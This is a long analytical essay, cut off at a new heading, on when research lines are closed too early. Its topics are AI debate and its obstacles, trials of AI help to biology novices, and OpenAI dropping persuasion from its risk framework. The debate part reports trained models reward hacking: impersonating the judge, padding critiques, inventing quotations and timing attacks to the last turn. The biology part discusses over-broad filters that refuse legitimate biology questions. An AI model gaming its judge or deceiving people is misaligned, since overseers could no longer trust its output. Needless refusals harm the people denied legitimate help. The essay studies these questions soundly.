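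Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any given prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward low in this way and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, even if the prover's claims are impossibly hard to check. But this result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out the rare catastrophic mistake that Redwood's injury project was about.

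The problem is worse for an honest prover. Suppose it makes 20 true claims, and its answer holds only if all of them are true. The estimator again gives each claim a 5% chance of being false, which can be enough doubt to defeat the answer. The prover can again show only that one of these numbers is off by 5 points, so it looks just like the dishonest prover. The theorem therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only under two assumptions.

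The first is stability. Let ε be the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims is misjudged. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, however the mistakes are arranged. For a chain of 20 claims that must all hold, ρ is 20. In a more robust example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the conclusion is whatever most studies of a drug find, and two-thirds find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed, so ρ is 4.

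The second assumption is provability, meaning that the AI system can correctly answer every smaller question in its own argument. Barnes and Christiano had worried that this might not hold. For example, a physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer because of an instinct built up over hundreds of problems, but be unable to turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as arguments get deeper or less stable. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels and the final round is worth up to 1. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/160,000 if ρ is 20. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's reward below a threshold of about that size. The proven bound on its computation grows with the square of the precision it needs, so the bound is nearly 400,000 times larger for the less stable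 argument. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each level, which is about a billion billion for 20 claims. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might need far less computation, but nobody could use them as they stand to certify a real system.

Definitions in this area are easy to get wrong. An early preprint defined stability in a way that introduced an error into its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and corrected. One researcher was impressed by the work but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the title misleading. The July 2026 revision keeps the title but claims only to mitigate the problem.

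The obstacle seems narrower than it was in 2020, and most of what remains is whether the two assumptions hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that no version of their protocol can tell true answers from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable, so the protocol rejects both. This makes debate safer, because a dishonest debater can no longer win with an unstable argument, but it also makes debate less useful, because an honest debater can now lose with one. How much less useful depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, and the two groups disagree about that. Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions to lack them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many uncertain claims all being exactly right, and that conclusions in science and law usually rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence.

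### The UK AI Security Institute

Some of this theory came out of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he officially started there as a research director in April 2024, and he did his share of the prover-estimator work while there. In May 2025 the institute's alignment team published a research agenda, and a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) based on debate appeared the same week. That August the institute's Alignment Project, a funding programme, listed open problems for specialists in other fields. The lists for complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and two other areas link to the 2020 post, so the institute was treating the obstacle as a problem for outside specialists to help solve.

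Irving has since left, for family reasons, and 80,000 Hours introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. He has now worked on debate at four organisations, counting OpenAI and DeepMind. That may partly explain why this line of research has persisted, since a method with a committed inventor is less likely to disappear when one team stops working on it.

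### Experiments with trained debaters

The most encouraging experiment so far addresses a different problem, reward hacking. A language model trained on another model's verdicts tends to learn to fool that judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

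Without an opponent, the model soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic (the same model, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong), accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The researchers care more that accuracy didn't collapse, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

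The critic cheated as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge found convincing regardless of their content, and it won almost every debate. The team had to limit critiques to 150 words. Even then the critic used bold text and capitals, and with a weaker judge it made up quotations. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since developers would use only the first model's answer and discard the rest of the debate. They are less happy about the word limit, because it may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

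Another group ran a similar experiment in 2026 with smaller, openly available models. Accuracy rose too, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic learned to say at first that a solution looked correct and then attack it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

Neither experiment tests the 2020 obstacle. The debates were short and never narrowed to a smaller claim. The DeepMind judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, whereas obfuscated arguments are dangerous because the judge can't work out the answer and neither debater can find the flaw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate worked better than advice from a single AI only when the judge's capability was above some threshold. Debate may therefore offer no advantage when the questions are far beyond the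 judge's ability.

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou reported what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported a failure of incentives. The theorem describes what happens at an equilibrium, where neither side can do appreciably better by changing its strategy. Training may never have reached one, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. It still matters in practice, because a developer needs training to reach an equilibrium.

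A more direct test would be to train a prover to use the 2020 recipe on questions that the judge cannot answer alone, then count how many false answers the protocol accepts and how many true ones it rejects. Barnes and Christiano disagree with the later theorists about the second number.

### What closing the line would have cost

If everyone had read the 2020 post as proof that debate can't work, the clearest loss would have been the theory, including the idea that a debater can do well by stating its uncertainty honestly. The 2026 training result might still have been produced, since it needs little beyond the 2018 proposal, but Brown-Cohen worked on both the theory and the training result and might not have been there to do the latter. The measured benefits lost so far would be about two percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems and a more stable way to train. Nobody has shown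 that debate makes a dangerous system safe. Any larger loss would be on tasks without checkable answers, where debate may help and which the DeepMind team plans to try next.

Wrongly ending research on debate would also have meant judging it by its most ambitious goal. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to learn anything that a model knows. The DeepMind team has the more modest aim of a training signal that is harder to cheat, which obfuscated arguments threaten less. An obstacle to a research line's most ambitious goal can easily be mistaken for an obstacle to the whole line.

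Much less would have been lost if only a single team had stopped, because Barnes and Christiano had published their rules, their failed fixes and a recipe for the arguments that beat them, so others could carry on. MIRI published no such account of its 2017 work. Barnes and Christiano also came close to stating a reopening condition, a result named in advance that would justify resuming a stopped line of research. They asked for a restricted class of arguments that debaters could reliably handle, and stable arguments are a fair attempt at one.

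Prover-estimator debate would have been hard to reach by simply persisting in 2020, because its proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, a technique whose standard reference is from 2021. A team that had spent 2020 trying harder would probably not have had that technique. This supports pausing and coming back later, though it is easy to mistake for a case against ever pausing.

### When to return to an abandoned approach

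A change in tools or aims is an obvious reason to return to an old approach. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives a less obvious reason, which applies when nothing about the approach has changed. In his model, a researcher wants to solve a problem and can think of a new approach at any time, at a cost. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one eventually succeeds, and does so faster if the problem is easy. The researcher doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is, so a failure may be due to a flawed approach or a hard problem.

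If the difficulty is known, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of effort and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the failure of other approaches can be a reason to return to an earlier one.

Suppose that an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Per unit of effort, a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 1 on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. After 2 units of effort, a valid approach will still have failed with probability e⁻² (about 0.14) if the problem is easy and e⁻⁰·² (about 0.82) if it is hard, an average of 0.48. A flawed approach will certainly have failed. The chance that the approach is valid is therefore

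0.5 × 0.48 / (0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5) ≈ 32%

If the researcher knew that the problem was easy, the same failure would lower the chance to 12%.

Now suppose the researcher tries a second approach for 2 units and it also fails. This suggests that the problem is harder, so the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach, and the chance that the first approach is valid rises to 36%.

| Effort so far, all without success | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is valid | Expected success rate, first approach | Expected success rate, a new approach |
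| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 2 units on the first approach | 62% | 32% | 0.074 | 0.223 |
| 2 units on each of two approaches | 72% | 36% | 0.066 | 0.176 |

The first approach has become more likely to be valid but less likely to succeed soon, because a valid approach to a hard problem is slow. The researcher returns to it because new approaches have lost even more appeal and each takes resources to start. In one of Wu's examples, the researcher works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then splits effort between both until 2.25 before starting a third. The more approaches have failed, the longer the researcher should work on all of them before looking for another.

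This supports going back to debate only if its rivals have also been disappointing, since the model treats them all as attempts at one problem with one unknown difficulty. The model also leaves out opportunity cost. Wu assumes that the researcher has no better use of their time and no research costs, so if even a hard problem can be solved eventually, the best policy is to keep looking for new approaches until one succeeds. The model can therefore help a team divide its effort within a problem, but not decide whether to leave that problem for a different one.

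Wu also considers an investor who funds an entrepreneur to solve the problem in return for part of the proceeds. Both want a solution as soon as possible, but the investor can't see or dictate how the entrepreneur looks for it. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of developing each new approach but gets only a share of the reward for success, so he tries too few approaches and spends too long on each. If both know how hard the problem is, the best contract within the class Wu analyses gives the entrepreneur a share that shrinks the longer he takes to succeed. If they don't, the investor may have to raise the share for a while to keep a discouraged entrepreneur looking.

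Wu proves this for entrepreneurs, but researchers on grants are in a similar position. A researcher who leaves a familiar method has to spend months learning another, perhaps without publishing anything, while most of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to other people. Grant-makers can't usually offer a share of the proceeds, but they could pay for those months, including any spent learning a method that somebody else stopped using.

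## Trials of AI help with biology: whether a null result can close a question about a threat

A failed experiment counts against a safety method such as debate, but an experiment that finds no sign of a threat is good news, and the difficulty is knowing how far to trust it. The threat here is that language models might give people with little laboratory experience meaningful help in making a pathogen. Researchers call this help uplift, and usually measure it by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The largest trial in a real laboratory found no significant uplift, yet developers kept adding safeguards. The safeguards still make sense because the trial ruled out only fairly large effects, and only for models that are no longer the best available.

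### The 2025 trial

The best-known early studies tested planning, not laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two from 2024. OpenAI studied 100 people and found that GPT-4 made their answers about creating a biological threat at most slightly more accurate, a difference that could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. But a good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, and the few earlier studies of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

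*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. The participants then worked alone on low-risk tasks that need some of the same skills as making a virus. Staff supplied equipment and materials but no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

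The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Some other measures looked better for the models. On the easiest core task, 69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. But those 22 comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

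Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that having a language model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is about an 85% chance that language models helped at all.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The tasks were much harder than they expected, and so few people finished that the trial was much less sensitive. They later calculated its chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 or 3, which means two or three times as many successes for each failure. Their figures, converted into success rates, are as follows.

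| Success without a model | Success with a model | Chance of a significant result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18.8% (assumed in planning) | 40.4% | 90% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12.3% (odds ratio of 2) | about 36% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 17.4% (odds ratio of 3) | about 73% |

The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. With 12, its success rate would have been more than twice the internet group's, but the difference would still not have been significant. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

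The confidence interval is a better guide to what the trial ruled out. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside that interval. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey whose median forecasts implied a gain of 15 points, which is also far outside it.

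The trial is less conclusive if the effect is measured as a ratio. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (The pooled estimate for a typical task happens to have the same upper limit.) The researchers had planned for a ratio of about 2.1 and the forecasts implied about 2.3, both inside the interval. Because so few people succeeded without a model, the trial ruled out the gain people had expected in percentage points but not the gain they had expected as a multiple.

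Which measure is more useful depends on what one wants to predict. The difference in percentage points shows how many more people would succeed with AI in conditions like the trial's. The ratio may carry over better to other conditions, such as a year of practice instead of eight weeks, in which more people would succeed even without AI.

The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold increase in the success rate but weak evidence against a doubling. Four successes with a model against five without are about 2.6 times as likely if the models make no difference as if they double the success rate, assuming in each case whatever success rate without a model fits the data best. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 28%. The result is nearly 40 times as likely under no effect as under a fivefold increase, so someone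 who had thought those two equally likely should lower the chance of a fivefold increase from 50% to about 2.5%.

A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

### How long the result holds

In a reflection published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors counted four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. The results came out six months after the last session. A null result for one set of models is weak evidence about better ones, whereas a large effect would probably persist, since later models are seldom worse at biology. A finding that models can't help novices can therefore be relied on for only months, rather than the years that a positive finding can last.

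How long this null result stays informative depends on what caused it. The models often gave wrong answers on one core task, and newer models may no longer do so. Other causes seem likely to last longer. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that people needed to see the work done. Participants who used the models more did no better at the easiest core task. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, so many of them may not have known how to use the models well. People will get better at using models, but probably more slowly than developers release new ones.

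It is also unclear how the trial compares with a real attempt. Participants had a free laboratory and free materials, which an attacker would have to find, but they worked alone and for only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial. The 2026 trials are mostly small tests, run by developers, of experts doing written tasks. Anthropic ran one on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5, it gave five three-person teams a planning exercise, and compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

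Anthropic's strongest evidence of expert-level help came from a defensive exercise. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist did better than all the pairs with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

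That may be right, but six pairs are too few to show that expertise no longer matters, just as nine finishers were too few to show that models don't help. If the ranking had been pure chance, non-specialists would have taken both top places one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. Graders did estimate that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, which is better evidence that the tools helped, although it is a judgement and not a measurement.

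### Who would act on another trial

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, according to METR. The co-author thinks that good staff are scarcer than money and that later trials would be quicker to set up. He would like a trial about every six months.

Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without one, the median would be 0.7%.

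The forecasters didn't expect such a result. Their median forecast for a 2026 repeat was that 7% of the model group would succeed, and half the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. If they are right, a repeat of the same size would most likely produce another null result and change few minds. But they were badly wrong about the first trial, and Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

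Even a small chance of an alarming result might justify the price of repeating the trial. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a repeat would find the fivefold difference, which would raise the estimated annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. At $1 trillion an outbreak, the extra 0.4 percentage points add $4 billion a year in expected damage. A $1.9 million trial would pay for itself if the alarming result led people to remove about 2.4% of that extra risk for one year. The 2% is invented and the forecasts are guesses, but the trial is cheap enough that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

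The harder condition to meet is that somebody would act on the result. A developer that already blocks dangerous biology questions might do little more after an alarming result, and would be unwise to remove its safeguards because of a null result for last year's models. Judged by whether it could change a decision, another trial is worth little to that developer. It would be worth more to a developer about to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. That developer would need the result before release, whereas METR's proposal of a trial every six months assumes that developers can tighten safeguards later. Governments could also use the result when deciding whether to require safeguards.

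Written tests of biological knowledge cost about as much to develop as the trial did (the co-author estimates $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another), but developers can cheaply rerun them on every new model. These tests used to be informative, because a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to be much help. But by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so another high score on such a test would add little information.

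Testing people on a computer has a similar weakness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the tasks involved no laboratory work. The gap between that figure and the trial's result suggests that computer tasks considerably overstate what novices can do in a laboratory.

A shorter laboratory study might be the best compromise. Active Site points out that differences are easier to detect on tasks at which about half of people succeed. Repeating only the easiest core task with each year's models would show fairly quickly whether the models were becoming more useful, although succeeding at that task falls far short of succeeding at all the core tasks.

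### Safeguards without definitive evidence

The main developers did not wait for a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 OpenAI treated its new product ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the first time it had done so for biological risk. The category is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past it even if no single improvement looked important.

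That is a sensible answer to the problem with testing each model only against the one before. But the evidence was mixed. Seven outside experts who tried the system thought it could help users considerably, especially graduate students with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced people would still need practical skills, and that the system's mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months. The trial, then under way, later gave much the same impression.

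OpenAI made the same precautionary judgement about gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, in August. The trial's participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, so the result is at best a partial check on that decision. The trial also measured how novices did on average, whereas OpenAI's category concerns what a model could do for a single novice, who might be unusually able or persistent.

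A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In June 2026, the company wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed this threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It therefore restricted advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version of the model for general use.

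Also in June, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons was limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, describes additional safeguards that stop the model from doing certain biology tasks.

### Whether the precautions are excessive

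The case against these precautions is that the only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices, while the safeguards definitely hinder legitimate users. Most people who ask a model about biology are students, doctors or researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch from Fable 5 to an older model. Anthropic admits that it put the coverage of its filters ahead of their precision so that it could release the model sooner. Even if the average refusal rate over all users is tiny, refusals can be a serious nuisance to biologists, who will meet most of them. If models become as useful to science as their developers hope, blocking legitimate work will do more harm.

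Defenders reply that the possible loss is so large that a developer shouldn't wait for proof. In *Risky Business*, analysts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as "High" without definitive evidence. Another reason to act early is that good safeguards take months to build. METR's contributor wants developers to have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need, partly because early use gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals.

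Whether the safeguards are worth having depends on the probability of an outbreak as well as the loss it would cause. Otherwise, every precaution against a conceivable catastrophe would be justified. Suppose the safeguards cost society $100 million a year in lost research and would prevent half of AI-assisted outbreaks, each costing $1 trillion. They are worth having if the yearly chance of such an outbreak without them is above 0.02%. That is a tenth of the forecasters' 0.2% for all outbreaks caused by people, and it seems plausible, though far from certain, that AI would add that much risk. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, the break-even chance rises to 0.2%, so AI would have to add as much risk as the forecasters estimate for all human causes together.

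The 2025 trial doesn't settle which of those two cases holds. The median forecaster lowered their estimate of the risk by a third after seeing it, but here a tenfold difference in the burden of the safeguards moves the break-even point tenfold. A developer could quickly learn more about that burden by having independent biologists review a sample of the questions its filters block. If most of the blocked questions turned out to be harmless and important, the developer could narrow the filters without deciding whether the threat was real.

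## Persuasion by AI: removed from one developer's list of tracked risks and added to another's

OpenAI adopted its biology safeguards without proof that the threat was real, but in April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the list of risks for which it promises to test its most advanced models. Fourteen months later, researchers reported that AI could out-argue champion debaters. Dropping persuasion may have been false closure, depending on why OpenAI did it. The experiments show that AI is good at persuading people, which matters a great deal if OpenAI had doubted that and much less if it had some other reason.

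### What OpenAI stopped doing

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for deciding which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards a model needs before release. In the first version, a 2023 beta, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

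When OpenAI tracks a capability, it tests each covered model for it, and a group of senior staff reviews the results. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. When it removed persuasion from the list, OpenAI gave up its promise to measure persuasion before each major release and to hold a model back if the result was bad enough.

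OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also lists what would replace the tracking of persuasion. OpenAI would rely on its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), on restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It was also supporting technical standards and state laws on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). None of this requires anyone to find out how persuasive a new model is before releasing it.

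Most of what OpenAI removed was persuasion of the public. Some other kinds of persuasion are still in the framework under different names. Version 2 has a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. Two of these are long-range autonomy, which includes tricking people into giving a model access to something, and undermining safeguards, which includes deception. OpenAI's reviewers would therefore still be concerned about a model that could talk an engineer into switching off its monitoring.

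### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and measurable, so that test scores closely follow the potential for harm. It must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure can prevent it.

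OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion in one sentence, which said that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The first half suggests that severity was the reason. The second half could refer to any of the five criteria, and OpenAI didn't say which of them persuasion fails. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society. That argument is about who should deal with persuasion, and it could be right even if the harm were severe.

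The most natural reading is that persuasion failed the severity criterion. A dishonest campaign that swings an election does serious damage, but it doesn't in itself kill thousands of people. Still, the criterion requires only a plausible way for severe harm to happen. A campaign that persuaded enough people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands, and one that started a run on several large banks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars within days. OpenAI may have found such cases too unlikely, or thought that people could already cause them without AI, and it would have been useful to know which.

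OpenAI later gave a better argument for dropping the test. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws, says that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after release, not by evaluating models beforehand. If OpenAI would release the same model with the same monitoring whatever its persuasion score, the test is worth nothing to OpenAI, though it might still be worth something to an election regulator or a rival developer.

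### Objections to the removal

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted some of the other changes but was "definitely not okay" with removing persuasion from the tracked risks. He had thought its inclusion one of the best things about the first version, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't even made persuasion a Research Category.

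That second point is hard to answer, because OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks off the tracked list at the same time but put them on the research list. A capability doesn't have to meet the five criteria to be on that list, so failing them is no reason to leave persuasion off. Adding it would also have required little work. For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how the harm could happen, work on better measurements and publish summaries where feasible, and its senior reviewers periodically consider whether to change the rules. OpenAI says it is studying persuasion anyway, so it mainly avoided the obligation to review and report.

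Other reactions were milder. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of one of its own core risks.

### The opposite choice at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for this risk. Such a level is a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer acts to reduce it. A model reaches the manipulation level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to result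 in additional harm "at severe scale". Before the public release of a model that has reached a relevant level, Google reviews a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk enough.

Google also set a high threshold for harm. The two companies seem to disagree about whether persuasion could ever cause that much harm, or perhaps about whether to track it before anyone knows. Google's definition has the advantage of covering only high-stakes contexts, which excludes most of what people mean by persuasion, such as advertising and ordinary political argument. OpenAI could have narrowed its category in the same way instead of removing it.

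The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models have to assess. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with this code, and the framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is also lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher, so a risk can reasonably be on one list and not the other.

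The EU's decision got OpenAI to name manipulation as a risk again, but its practical effect on the company has been modest so far. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it does not yet estimate how probable or severe the harm would be. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It still prefers to deal with manipulation by monitoring.

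### AI against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The preprint was first posted in June 2026 and later extended with a follow-up survey. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

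In the main design, a participant in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with someone trying to increase it, and then rated it again. The researchers chose at random whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders' strategy was to supply information, which had done best in the group's large 2025 experiments on political persuasion.

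The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The "selected" members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament.

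| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could use it to practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

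The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of such claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims.

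The last experiment measured donations, because people give up nothing when they change a rating on a scale. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

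These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

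The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who had agreed to have a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that getting a stranger to read an AI's messages for a quarter of an hour is much harder outside a study. The number of people a campaign reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

A calculation with invented numbers supports them. Suppose a campaign in a country with 40 million voters gets a million of them to have such a conversation with an AI, and 3% of those switch from the main rival to the campaign's candidate. Those 30,000 votes would change the margin by 0.15 percentage points. If people as good as the debaters held the same conversations, and votes moved in proportion to the ratings, they would win about 19,000 votes. The AI's extra skill therefore adds 11,000 votes, enough to decide only a very close election. But a million 14-minute conversations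 would take roughly 140 people a year of full-time work. Only a rich campaign could pay for that, while an AI could do it for far less.

### Judging the closure by its reason

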